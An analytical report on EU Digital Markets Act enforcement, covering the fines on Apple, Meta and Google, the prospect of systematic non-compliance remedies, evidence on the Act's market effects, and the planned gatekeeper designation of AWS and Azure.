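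Meta's case was about consent to combining personal data. From late 2023, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU had to choose between personalised advertising and a monthly subscription without advertisements. The Commission found that this broke Article 5(2), because Meta offered no equivalent version that used less personal data. It also found that users could not freely consent when the only alternative was to pay.

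Both fines were a small fraction of the legal maximum, which was about €36 billion for Apple and €15 billion for Meta. Apple reported sales of $391 billion for the financial year that ended in September 2024, or about €361 billion at that year's average exchange rate. Its €500 million fine was 0.14% of that. Meta reported $164.5 billion for 2024, or about €152 billion, and its €200 million fine was 0.13% of that.

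Meta announced a new option in December 2025, more than seven months after the decision. From 2026, it would let people share less data and see less-personalised advertisements without paying. The European Commission said it would collect evidence on how the option worked and how many people chose it.

Apple took longer to reach terms that the Commission welcomed. It first relaxed its restrictions while keeping a complicated system of fees. In August 2026 it announced that a single set of terms would apply from 1 October to all developers who distribute apps in the EU. Apple (2026) said these terms resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution.

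Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) gives the new rates. A developer pays Apple 26% of a sale made through Apple's payment system, 20% if the app uses another payment system, and 15% if the app sends the customer elsewhere to buy. On a €10 subscription, a developer that sends the customer to its website instead of using Apple's payment system would save €1.10 in commission, before its own payment processing costs.

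A 15% charge seems hard to reconcile with a duty to allow steering "free of charge", even if some payment for finding a new customer is acceptable. The Commission's spokesperson welcomed Apple's terms and promised to monitor them, but that is not a formal finding that they comply.

Meta challenged its fine in the General Court on 4 July 2025, and Apple challenged its fine on 7 July. Both cases were pending when the Commission reported on them in May 2026. If Apple's challenge to its fine takes as long as its challenge to its designation did (about two years and eight months), the judgment will come in early 2028.

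### The Google decisions

In two more decisions on 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting developers on Google Play, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Each case had taken almost 28 months, more than twice as long as the cases against Apple and Meta.

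The Google Play decision closely resembles the one against Apple. Google prevented developers from freely promoting offers and making contracts with users through other channels. The Commission also confirmed its preliminary view that Google's steering fees were too high and were charged for too long.

The search decision was harder because the Commission had to determine where a search engine ends and another service begins. Google's results pages contain links, which are clearly search results, but also panels where people can compare hotels by price and date, translate a phrase or play solitaire.

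Google argued that all of these panels were search results, since the Act defines results to include information in any format. The Commission agreed about the format but looked at what each panel did. It treated a panel as a separate service if people could use it to compare offers with a view to buying, or to do something unrelated to searching the web. It did the same if the panel's content came from selected suppliers instead of a search of the whole web. This applied to Google's sports results because they relied mostly on licensed data.

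On this basis the Commission found that Google had favoured nine of its own services over similar ones from other companies. It reached this finding without showing that users considered the services interchangeable or that anyone had been harmed. A rival was also not treated equally if it had to become Google's business partner to get the same prominence, because that made it a supplier to Google's own service.

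Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the result "product degradation" and said that Google was having to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants, as The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reports. Under the decision, Google can either give rival services the same prominence or remove its own panels. Walker still has a point, because a phone screen has little room for equally prominent panels from a dozen hotel sites, so removal may be the easier way to comply even if users liked the feature.

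Google had 60 days to comply, until about 21 September 2026. It had already begun testing changes to its shopping, hotel and flight results, which the Commission called substantial progress. It had also changed its terms on Google Play. Reuters concluded from these steps that daily penalties were unlikely. The Commission was still discussing how Google would apply the search decision to its AI-generated answers.

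The full decision describes a less cooperative history. In its compliance reports of March 2025 and March 2026, Google maintained that its March 2024 measures were sufficient and said it had not changed them since. The tests may show that Google was preparing to comply, but they did not end the breach.

Google said it might challenge the fines in court. In September 2026 it appealed a separate specification decision on sharing search data (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

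An appeal doesn't change when a fine is due, although the company can provide a financial guarantee instead of paying. Appeals can take years to resolve. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled on a fine that the Commission had imposed on Google over Android in July 2018 under ordinary competition law.

A finding that a gatekeeper has breached the Act can also expose it to claims for damages. National courts may not contradict a Commission decision under the Act, so a rival that sues can rely on that finding, though it must still prove its own loss. Such claims can be expensive. In a competition-law case that Klarna Technologies brought in Stockholm over comparison shopping, PPC Land puts Google's loss at £950 million. That is more than Google's two Digital Markets Act fines combined.

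### Four fines of about half a day's turnover

| Decision | Fine | Annual turnover | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, App Store steering | €500 million | €361 billion | 0.14% |
| Meta, consent to combine data | €200 million | €152 billion | 0.13% |
| Alphabet, Google Search | €460 million | €356.5 billion | 0.13% |
| Alphabet, Google Play | €430 million | €356.5 billion | 0.12% |

Each fine is worth about half a day of the company's worldwide turnover, even though the companies, duties and lengths of the breaches differed. ComplexDiscovery's *Google's €890 million DMA penalty package starts a 60-day compliance clock* calculates that Google's fines combined come to about one fortieth of the 10% ceiling for a single decision.

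In the search decision, the Commission reduced Google's fine because the case was among the first under the Act and the first under Article 6(5). It found no aggravating circumstances, and Google had no earlier decision against it. If the Commission follows the same reasoning, future fines should be higher, since it will be harder to treat the law as new.

Periodic payments could already be much more costly than the fines. At the maximum rate, each of the four fines equals nine or ten days of payments. The Commission does not appear to have imposed periodic payments. It has apparently relied on the possibility of imposing them during negotiations, which may explain why gatekeepers have tended to make their larger concessions around or after a formal decision.

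The European consumer organisation BEUC thinks these methods have not achieved enough. Its *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) gathers the evidence BEUC sent the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026 and concludes that six of the seven gatekeepers probably still break the Act "far too often". BEUC campaigns for stricter enforcement, and the Commission has not ruled on most of the suspected breaches it presents as evidence. But BEUC is also one of the few organisations that have examined the conduct of so many gatekeepers over a full year.

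### Pressure from the United States

Five of the seven gatekeepers the Commission supervises are large American technology companies, and Booking's parent company is also American. President Donald Trump's administration has threatened tariffs in response to European action against such companies. The threats were public when the Commission fined Google (McNeil, 2026, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*). Asked about the threats, Ribera said the Commission's duty was to make sure companies respected EU law.

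It is much harder to establish whether the threats changed the timing of a decision. In April 2026, Kirkwood described rumours that cases had stalled and that the EU's technology rules were part of its trade talks with Washington. Aline Blankertz of Rebalance Now, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power, criticised the Commission's review of the Act for not mentioning American pressure.

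The order of events in 2026 fits those rumours. In May the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Google Search case was almost finished and awaited a decision by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. According to MEXC's summary, the report appeared soon after the EU put a customs deal with the United States into force. By July the Commission planned to finish most of its cases against American companies that summer, according to the German news item *EU will DMA-Verfahren gegen Apple, Google und Meta abschließen* (2026). The Commission imposed the two fines later that month.

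Officials may have waited until the trade deal was safe, but no published document confirms this, and Google's cases were slow for other reasons. Apple and Meta received their preliminary findings about three months after their cases opened. Google received its findings after almost twelve months, on 19 March 2025, and most of that time fell before Trump returned to office. Google's cases took about fifteen months longer than the other two, and about nine months of that gap had built up by the time of the preliminary findings.

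The search case was also more complicated. It covered nine services, and Google says it proposed more than 40 solutions. The Commission held ten meetings with the company and several workshops with other businesses to discuss them. Trade pressure can explain at most part of the delay, perhaps some months at the end.

Pressure from Washington might instead have affected the size of the fines. This is difficult to test because all four fines under the Act date from Trump's second term, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. The Commission fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, during a tariff dispute, so the pressure did not stop enforcement altogether.

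### Article 18 and systematic non-compliance

Under Article 18, the Commission can go beyond fines if a gatekeeper has systematically broken its duties and has maintained, strengthened or extended its position.

The three decisions that establish systematic non-compliance must fall in the eight years before the Commission opens its Article 18 investigation. They can concern different duties and services. A decision that a gatekeeper has disobeyed a specification decision or interim measures also counts. The Act doesn't state that three decisions are the only possible proof, but the Commission would take a considerable legal risk by acting on fewer.

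The condition about the company's position looks easy to meet, because a company that is still a gatekeeper for the same services has, on an ordinary reading, maintained its position. No court has yet interpreted the phrase.

The Commission must open a market investigation and, within six months, send the company its preliminary findings. It must also publish a summary so that others can comment on the remedies it is considering. The investigation must end within twelve months, though the Commission can extend it by up to six months. These deadlines are firmer than in an ordinary non-compliance case, where the Commission only has to try to finish on time.

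The Commission can then impose any behavioural or structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary to ensure that the company complies with the Act. For example, it might require Google to show rival hotel services in a particular way (a behavioural remedy) or to sell its own hotel service (a structural one). Article 18 doesn't oblige the Commission to try a behavioural remedy first, but a company ordered to sell a business would argue that a milder remedy would have worked.

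The Commission may also temporarily ban the gatekeeper from making acquisitions, but only those that involve services or data collection affected by the systematic non-compliance.

The gatekeeper cannot offer binding commitments until this stage. If the Commission accepts them, it closes the investigation, but it can reopen it if the company breaks the commitments or they prove ineffective. A company that disobeys a remedy or a binding commitment faces another fine of up to 10% of turnover, as well as daily payments.

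### How close each gatekeeper is

The Commission had adopted four non-compliance decisions by early December 2026, as far as public announcements show.

| Gatekeeper | Decisions | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon, Booking, ByteDance, Microsoft | 0 | 3 |

Alphabet is the closest, and the Commission has another case open against it. Google ranks parts of publishers' websites lower in its search results if they carry content from commercial partners. Google says this policy targets abuse of a site's reputation, but publishers often earn money from such partnerships. The Commission opened proceedings on 13 November 2025 to examine whether the policy denies publishers fair access to Google Search.

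If the Commission found a breach in December 2026, thirteen months after opening the case, it could immediately begin an Article 18 investigation, which would have to end by December 2027, or by June 2028 with the longest extension. The Act sets no minimum length, so the Commission could in theory act sooner, but the iPadOS investigation took almost eight months, and a forced sale would raise much harder questions. The end of 2027 is therefore about the earliest realistic date for a structural remedy against any gatekeeper.

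If the publisher case took as long as the other two Google cases, the third decision would come in March 2028 and a remedy in about March 2029. If Google won that case, the Commission would need to find a different breach.

A second non-compliance decision against Apple seemed possible for some time. In April 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that Apple's terms for rival app stores broke Article 6(4). Its concerns included a fee for each installation, strict conditions for developers and a confusing installation process. Apple's new terms of October 2026 remove that fee and relax some of the conditions. If the Commission closes the case without a decision, Apple will still have only one non-compliance decision against it.

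If the Commission opened two new cases against Apple or Meta in December 2026 and met all its deadlines, it would adopt the second and third decisions against that company in December 2027 and could impose a remedy by December 2028. A gatekeeper with no decisions against it could receive three just as quickly, because the Commission is free to run three cases at once.

Alphabet received its first two decisions on the same day, so it had no chance to learn from one before receiving the other. Oddly, the definition means that a company could in principle be guilty of "systematic" non-compliance after three simultaneous first offences, without having disobeyed a Commission order. The rule for 20% fines is stricter in this respect, since it requires a new breach after an earlier decision. A court would probably consider this difference when judging whether a forced sale was proportionate.

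The count can also fall. The decisions against Apple and Meta will be too old to include from April 2033, and those against Alphabet from July 2034. If the General Court annulled one of these decisions, that decision would presumably stop counting immediately.

### Whether the threat of a break-up deters

A forced sale could cost a gatekeeper far more than any fine so far, so even a small risk of one might influence its behaviour. For example, a hypothetical 1% chance of losing €100 billion in value is an expected cost of €1 billion, more than Google's two fines combined. The risk also grows with each decision. Alphabet now has more reason to settle the publisher case, because a third decision would allow the Commission to use Article 18, whatever the fine.

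There is only weak evidence that companies think this way. Google kept its search measures unchanged for two years, although a structural remedy was possible under the Act throughout. It began testing more substantial changes only when a fine was close. Apple agreed to new app store terms while it faced a possible second decision, which is consistent with a working deterrent. But Apple also had good reasons to avoid another fine and end a long dispute with the Commission.

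Part of the problem is that the Commission usually prefers an early settlement to a formal finding. When a company changes its conduct before the decision, the Commission closes the case, which then doesn't count as a non-compliance decision. This is sensible for the businesses affected, which need better terms more than a ruling. But it allows a gatekeeper to resist for a year or two in every case, concede shortly before the decision, and never come near three non-compliance decisions.

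Proportionality is another obstacle. The case for a sale is strongest where ownership creates the incentive to break the rules. Google favours its own hotel service, and would have less reason to discriminate against rivals if it sold that service. Selling Google Play would do less to curb excessive steering fees, since the new owner would have the same incentive to charge them. The Commission would therefore need to show how a sale would fix the particular breaches, and three unrelated decisions might not justify any single sale.

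Political pressure further weakens the threat of a breakup. If fines worth half a day's turnover bring warnings of tariffs, an order to break up an American company would provoke a much stronger reaction. Gatekeepers know this as well as the Commission does, so they are likely to take the threat less seriously.

The temporary ban on acquisitions is a more believable threat. It leaves the company's existing businesses intact, it ends after a limited period, and the Commission could lift it without reversing a sale. It could also matter in practice, since gatekeepers have reported more planned acquisitions each year. For a company that relies on buying promising start-ups, a ban of several years in search or app distribution might be more serious than another fine of the present size.

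## What has changed in the markets since 2024

The Commission imposed its first fines more than a year after the duties took effect, so many of the changes in these markets began with measures the gatekeepers designed themselves. Those measures have clearly changed how the gatekeepers behave, but it is less clear whether rivals have won customers from them, and there is little evidence yet on whether users are better off.

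### The Commission's verdict

The European Commission concluded in its review of 28 April 2026 that the Act had made digital markets fairer and more contestable and was "fit for purpose". Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) contains the detailed evidence, drawn from gatekeepers' compliance reports, the Commission's own monitoring, outside studies and public consultations. The main consultation received 290 responses, about 27% of them from respondents who declared a link to a gatekeeper, though this could be as ordinary as selling apps through its store.

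The Commission asked for numbers but received mostly opinions and descriptions. The table lists the main changes the Commission reported and its evidence that people or businesses were using them.

| Area | What gatekeepers changed | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers | Apple and Alphabet ask users to choose a browser | Aloha reported 250% more new users; Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France |
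| Search engines | Alphabet asks users to choose a search engine and offers rivals a licence to its search data | Ecosia, Qwant and DuckDuckGo grew; no meaningful demand for the data |
| App stores | Apple allows rival stores on iPhones and iPads | Five named stores opened; few public figures on users |
| Messaging | Meta lets other services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger | Two small services connected to WhatsApp |
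| Device features | Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft accept requests for access | Apple met 22 requests; Microsoft released seven solutions and Alphabet none |
| Combining personal data | Several gatekeepers ask for consent | Over 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some cases |
| Moving personal data | Gatekeepers offer new transfer tools | About 40 outside companies have connected to them |

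The middle column is strong evidence that companies changed their conduct, but the right-hand column is much weaker evidence that markets opened up. Aloha's 250% rise in new users, for example, does not show how many of them stayed or whether Apple and Google lost a significant number of users. Several of the figures come from the companies that gained, and most compare usage before and after a change, with no comparison to usage outside the EU.

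The review has also been criticized for what it left out. Küsters finds in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* that overall enforcement activity rose by 18% after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, but formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. The fall is a reason to doubt that enforcement was steadily getting stronger, although all four fines under the Act came after the inauguration.

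### Browsers

Some of the best evidence comes from browsers, because researchers can compare EU countries with others where phones did not have to show a choice screen. The Commission took its Firefox figures from *Browser choice?*, a post by Mozilla, which makes the browser. Mozilla reported that Firefox's daily users had risen by 99% in Germany and 111% in France a year after the first choice screens, but attributed part of the increase to new features.

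To separate the effect of choice screens from that of improvements to Firefox, in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared the browser's daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries, week by week from 2022 to 2025. Improvements alone should have raised use similarly in both groups, but it rose much faster in the EU. From the fifteenth month onward, use was 113% higher on Apple's devices than it would have been without choice screens, and 12% higher on Android. For phones and tablets together, the increase was 26%.

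The difference between Apple and Android probably reflects how many people saw the choice screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari, and later showed it again if Safari was still their default. On Android it appeared mainly when someone set up a new device, and only if Chrome was the default browser. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw the screen. That range depends on a survey about when people planned to replace their phones and on assumptions about Samsung devices.

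Design seems to have mattered too. The monthly estimates imply an increase on Apple's devices of about 12% in the first month and 54% in the third, after which growth almost stopped. It resumed in early 2025, after Apple removed the "Not Now" button and began requiring users to view the whole list. By the thirteenth month the increase had reached 98%. The study did not test the redesign separately, so the inference that it helped rests on the timing.

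Two of the seven authors work for Mozilla, which also supplied the data, yet Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* attributes the findings to "independent researchers". The authors disclose the connection, and comparing the results with other countries is still a sound method. A more important limit is that they had no data on other browsers, so they could not tell whether Firefox's new users came from Safari, Chrome or a smaller rival.

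The change looks much smaller when measured by market share. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) compared browser shares in EU countries with those in other high-income countries from 2017 to early 2025, using monthly data from StatCounter, which counts page views on more than 1.5 million websites. It used the countries' earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the Act. Chrome's share was 1.8 percentage points lower than that estimate. Firefox and Opera gained the most, but each gained less than half a point.

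These results are compatible because a large increase for a small browser barely changes the overall market. If a browser accounts for 0.5% of browsing on iPhones, doubling its use adds only half a percentage point, which could matter a great deal to the browser's business but little to Apple's. The market-share study also ends about a year after the first choice screens, before much of Firefox's later growth. Chrome's overall share may also hide some switching in both directions, since iPhone users can choose Chrome instead of Safari.

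Vasquez Duque estimates that the browser choice screen the EU required of Microsoft in 2010 also had a small effect, reducing Internet Explorer's share by about two percentage points. Google's search share fell by more than ten percentage points in Russia and Turkey, where authorities had restricted its deals with phone makers, and Huawei made the Russian search engine Yandex its default in Turkey. Yandex was already a strong rival in both countries, so similar rules might achieve less in the EU. Still, the contrast suggests that more people switch when the default changes than when they are asked to choose.

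Apple and Alphabet have also stopped contractually requiring other browsers to use their engines, but competition between browser engines has barely begun. Developers told the Commission that technical and contractual barriers still kept them from using their own engines. Open Web Advocacy's *The Digital Markets Act Is Delivering Real Wins* credits choice screens with helping small browsers on iPhones, but it also reports no comparable success for engines.

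### Search engines and maps

Choice screens have affected Google Search even less. Vasquez Duque estimates that the Act reduced its share by 0.56 percentage points, from above 95%. Ecosia was the only rival with a measurable gain, of less than 0.01 points. People may prefer Google, and a choice screen does not improve rivals' results.

The duty to share search data was meant to help rival search engines improve their quality, but rivals did not think Google's first offer was worth accepting. They told the Commission that it covered too little data, that the method for protecting users' privacy made the data less useful, and that the price and other terms needed to improve. The Commission has since specified what Google must provide, and Google has appealed, so no one has yet fairly tested whether better data would produce a stronger competitor.

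In January 2024 Google stopped letting people in the EU click on the map in its desktop search results and removed the link to Google Maps. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) compared 25 EU countries with countries outside the EU during the year before and the year after the change, and found that Google gave up this advantage without losing users.

Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% in the EU, but total visits to the Google Maps website did not change significantly. Neither Bing Maps nor the other rivals showed a reliable gain. People apparently took an extra step to reach Google Maps instead of switching to a rival. Visits to Google Maps also became about 5% shorter, and the share of visitors who left almost immediately rose by 16%.

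Google had removed its own link without replacing it with links to other map services, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if Google showed several services side by side. It does show that removing a shortcut can inconvenience users without helping competitors. Pape and Rossi recommend making alternatives more visible.

### Hotels, retailers and marketplaces

Google's changes to hotel results had a larger effect, but they hurt some of the businesses the Act was supposed to protect. Mirai, which helps hotels sell rooms through their own websites, compared 3,450 hotels in affected and unaffected markets from January to April 2024. PhocusWire reports that Mirai found a 30% fall in clicks to hotel websites and a 36% fall in direct bookings in the affected markets.

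10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2024) reports an eight-month follow-up in which the share of direct bookings that came through Google Hotels, Google's hotel-comparison service, fell from 13.4% to 8.9% in the EU. This is a drop of about a third, so the earlier 36% figure probably referred to bookings through this service rather than all direct bookings. Google's share across all its channels fell by only about 1%, because hotels received more bookings through its advertisements and ordinary search results.

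Another hotel technology company, D-EDGE, found a 20% fall in unpaid traffic to hotel websites in early 2024. Hospitality Net's *The EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) is changing Google Search* adds that the hotels' cost of selling rooms directly rose from 3.3% to 3.9% of revenue, while online travel agencies increased their share of revenue to 62.7%. D-EDGE compared EU hotels only with their own results a year earlier, so other changes in the travel market may explain part of these shifts. The hotels' total online revenue rose by 11%, so a smaller share of direct sales did not necessarily mean less money.

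Both companies make money from direct bookings, so they have an incentive to publicise any decline. Mirai thought booking sites such as Booking.com and Expedia had most likely gained the missing clicks, but it could not trace them. If it was right, the ban on self-preferencing moved some business from independent hotels to another gatekeeper. Trade associations told the Commission much the same, reporting that some retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their unpaid search traffic and some small hospitality firms 20% to 30% of their web traffic or direct sales.

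These effects come from the layout Google chose in 2024, which the Commission later found breached the Act, so they are poor evidence of what the duty would do if Google complied. A layout that gave hotels' own websites and booking sites equally good positions could have quite different results.

Under the Act, Booking also dropped contract terms that had stopped hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the review that this has led to lower prices, but it gives no price data. Hotel associations complain that Booking's ranking algorithm can still penalise a hotel for charging less on its own website.

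Some evidence suggests that Amazon changed its behaviour before it had to. Pape and Rossi cite a 2024 study by the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found that Amazon's products lost some of their ranking advantage after the Commission designated the company in September 2023. The duties did not apply until March 2024. A fairer ranking gives other sellers a better chance, but does not by itself show that they sold more or that shoppers paid less.

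### App stores, messaging and devices

The Act created a market for alternative app stores on iPhones and iPads. Apple's App Store used to be the only place to get ordinary apps, but people can now also use the Epic Games Store, Aptoide, AltStore PAL, mobivention and Skich. The European Commission asks these stores how many people install them but says public figures are difficult to obtain, so there is little public evidence of how important the stores have become.

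Epic Games, a long-standing opponent of Apple, said that 65% of people who started to install its store on an Apple device used to give up before finishing, and that this fell to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. This is good evidence that Apple's original process put people off, though it does not measure how many people wanted a second app store.

Apple's fees and conditions also discouraged developers. Its new terms took effect only in October 2026, so little of the evidence so far reflects them. Fees and conditions have held back independent payment services too. Apple and Alphabet no longer require developers to use their payment systems, but developers told the Commission that the terms for sending customers to outside offers still made it unattractive to leave those systems.

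Messaging is at an even earlier stage. BirdyChat and Haiket have connected to WhatsApp, while other services have expressed interest but have not connected. A new service that connects no longer has to persuade all of a person's friends to join, though it still has to attract that person. Small services can do this by offering something WhatsApp lacks, such as BirdyChat's links to productivity tools.

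Specific gains in device features are easy to identify, but their overall effect is hard to measure. An independent alarm app can now wake an iPhone user without keeping the screen on all night, and another app can send emergency text messages in the background. Open Web Advocacy also credits the Act with making AirDrop file sharing possible between iPhones and Android phones, including outside the EU. Apple received 102 requests for access between May and December 2025, so there is some demand. It is unclear whether makers of watches and headphones will sell more as a result, and several of the features they need most are only now becoming available.

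### Control over personal data

Many people refuse when a gatekeeper uses a consent screen to ask whether it may combine their data. Of all the changes, this is the best evidence that people use a right the Act gave them.

The European Commission's refusal rates are difficult to interpret because it did not name the gatekeepers they came from. A rate of 90% on one screen and a much lower rate on another might reflect differences in the services, the users, or the colour and position of a button. The Commission sets no target for refusals and says it cares only that the choice is real and unbiased. That is sensible, since many users can accept even when the choice is presented fairly.

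More refusals should also reduce the gatekeepers' data advantage over smaller companies, but the Commission has not shown by how much. A company with hundreds of millions of users may keep its advantage by learning from those who agree. Meta's less personalised advertising option could be a better test because it affects the company's main source of income, but Meta introduced it only in January 2026.

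Fewer people have used the tools for moving data. The Commission counts thousands of users, very few compared with the number of people on these platforms. In December 2025, Apple and Alphabet released a test version of an easier way to switch between iPhones and Android phones, which may appeal to many more. It moves messages, photos, passwords and data from other companies' apps.

### Costs and delayed features

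The gatekeepers say compliance is expensive. The European Commission accepts that it has a cost, but its review gives no total. The Commission expects the cost to fall as companies start to design products with the rules in mind from the start. The companies know what they spend, but they have a reason to exaggerate, and some of that spending may go on defending arrangements that do not comply.

The Commission also says that the Act imposes no compliance costs on other companies. This is correct in the narrow sense that hotels and app developers have no duties under it. But the hotels that paid more for advertising after Google changed its results bore a cost, and small companies told the Commission that uncertainty about their interoperability rights forced them to spend a lot of time and money exercising those rights.

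Some changes have harmed users, such as the loss of the flight and hotel features that Google complained about after its fine. Google blames the law for this in *New competition rules come with trade-offs*, but the Commission believes Google could comply and still give users a good experience.

Apple has delayed features in the EU and blamed the Act's interoperability rules. Its Apple Intelligence tools reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and those in the EU in spring 2025. Live translation through AirPods arrived in the EU about three months late in 2025. At the end of that year, people in the EU still could not control an iPhone from a Mac, a feature Apple had introduced elsewhere in 2024.

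These delays are real, and users had no say in them. It is harder to tell how much of each delay was unavoidable, because Apple decides both how to build a feature and when to release it. Apple may need extra time to open a feature safely to other companies, but it also benefits if customers blame the law for the delay. Release dates alone are not enough to separate these explanations, and a list of missing features doesn't measure how much people would have valued them.

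Gatekeepers also argue that the Act weakens security and discourages invention. These could be its largest harms, but they are the hardest to measure, since nobody can count the products a company decided not to develop. The products that new competitors might create could be the Act's largest benefit, and they are just as hard to measure.

### Why two years is a short time

Some duties reach people only when they buy a new device. On Android, the effect of choice screens on Firefox was close to zero in the first month and took more than a year to reach 12%, so an evaluation in the summer of 2024 would have found almost no effect. Building a search engine, or a watch that uses newly opened iPhone features, takes longer still, and investors may wait until the courts have decided whether to uphold the duties.

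Comparisons between the EU and other countries become less reliable over time. If a gatekeeper makes a change worldwide, as Apple did with AirDrop, users outside the EU benefit too, so a comparison will understate the Act's effect. Products can also arrive at different times for other reasons. Google added AI-written summaries to its search results in the United States in May 2024 but only began adding them in the EU in March 2025, so a difference in search habits during those months could come from the summaries as well as the Act.

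The Commission will report again in 2029 and is considering a more structured way of measuring the Act's effects. Well before then, it could publish data it already collects on installations of rival app stores and refusal rates for consent screens, broken down by company and month. Outside researchers could then test whether people's behaviour changed after a change in the rules or in a screen's design.

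## Designating cloud services: Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

So far, the Act has mostly affected services that people use directly, such as browsers, app stores and hotel search. Cloud computing is mostly invisible to the public. Companies rent computing power, storage and software tools from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure to run their websites, apps and internal systems. The Commission's preliminary view is that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for these services, even though neither service reaches the Act's user thresholds.

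### Why the largest providers miss the thresholds

Cloud computing has been on the Act's list of core platform services from the start. According to Recital 14, the listed services can "affect" large numbers of end users and business users. ICLE, a think tank that opposes the designations, reads "affect" as covering services that reach consumers indirectly. It therefore accepts that the Commission can, in principle, designate a cloud service.

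The Annex defines users much more narrowly. A cloud provider's end users are those who used its cloud services at least once in the month in return for some kind of payment. Its business users are those that offered their own cloud services from its infrastructure during the year.

If an online clothes shop with five million customers rents its servers from AWS, none of those customers count as AWS's end users, because they deal only with the shop. The shop probably doesn't count as a business user either, because it sells clothes, not cloud services. A company that sold accounting software over the internet from AWS servers would count as one business user, however many customers it had.

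AWS can support services that most Europeans use and still have fewer than 45 million end users of its own. Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the financial thresholds as corporate groups, so they fall short only on user numbers. The Commission chose to investigate whether the two services are gatekeepers despite those numbers, with no presumption that they are. It could instead have tried to change the counting method to include everyone who uses a hosted app, but a cloud provider often can't tell who those people are, and the same person might use dozens of apps on its servers.

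### From three investigations to a draft decision

On 17 November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants’ Cloud Power Probed as EU Weighs Inclusion in DMA* (2025) reported that the Commission was considering AWS, Azure and Google Cloud for designation, after several major cloud outages disrupted services worldwide. The next day the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure but not Google Cloud. It said the two "occupy very strong positions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s AWS and Microsoft Azure Face EU Probe Into Cloud Power* (2025).

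The Commission opened a third investigation on the same day to examine whether the Act's duties can deal effectively with unfair or anti-competitive practices in cloud computing. This investigation does not concern any particular company. The Dutch competition authority has supported the Commission in all three investigations as part of a joint investigative team.

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. It described AWS and Azure as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, with significant turnover and much more capacity and investment than their competitors. It also pointed to lock-in, high switching costs, and AI tools and partnerships that had become decisive in customers' choice of provider. The Commission took the two services' many years of leading the market as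 evidence of an entrenched position.

The companies could then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision and planned to designate both services the following month. The twelve-month target for finishing the investigations passed on 18 November without an announcement. On 30 November, *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* (Reuters, 2026) cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said the services would be designated and would face new obligations as well as the existing ones. *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) also described additional duties that day.

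The Commission had not publicly announced a final decision by 6 December 2026, when *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) described the designations as forthcoming. Amazon and Microsoft therefore had no duties under the Act for their cloud services at that point. If the Commission designated them later in December, they would have until June 2027 to comply.

A designation decision can only bring a service under duties that the Act already contains. Any new obligations would have to come from a delegated act based on the third investigation.

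### Whether a cloud service is a gateway

To designate AWS, the Commission has to show that AWS is "an important gateway for business users to reach end users". ICLE accepts that AWS and Azure are important but denies that they are gateways. It argues that a developer reaches customers through an app store, whereas a company that runs its app on AWS is buying an input, much as it buys electricity or payroll software. If supplying a vital input were enough, the Act could become a law about economic dependence in general. ICLE acknowledges that Amazon made nearly identical arguments in its own paper in June 2026.

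The comparison with electricity goes too far. The Commission can designate only the ten kinds of service on the Act's list, so a power company could never become a gatekeeper by selling electricity. Payroll software that runs in the cloud might raise a harder question.

ICLE is right, though, that a cloud provider has a different kind of power from an app store. A developer that left Apple's App Store would lose its easiest route to iPhone users, whereas a shop that moves from AWS to another provider keeps its web address and its customers, who may never notice the change. The Commission's treatment of Gmail also supports this point, since a business can serve its customers from any provider's computers, just as it can write to Gmail users from any email service.

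AWS does control access in a narrower sense. If its servers fail or it closes a customer's account, nobody can reach that customer's website until the site is running somewhere else. The outages before the investigations showed how many businesses can lose contact with their customers at once. The General Court described TikTok as an important route to customers that businesses need an account to use. That description could also fit AWS, although the judges were thinking of a social network with its own audience.

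The Commission's best reply is that legislators put cloud computing on the list. If a gateway had to bring businesses and consumers together directly, hardly any provider of servers and storage could qualify, and courts are reluctant to interpret a law in a way that leaves part of it without effect. ICLE tries to avoid this result by suggesting that a cloud service could still qualify in a market that tends to settle on one provider and stay with it. The gateway criterion would then depend largely on whether customers and competitors can challenge the provider, which the entrenchment criterion already covers. Of the three criteria, the gateway criterion looks the hardest for the Commission to defend in court.

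### How hard it is to leave

The evidence of lock-in is better. A company that builds an app around one provider's databases and security tools may have to rewrite much of it before it can move. Large collections of data also make moving harder, because programs work best close to the data they use and moving everything together is expensive. The industry calls this "data gravity".

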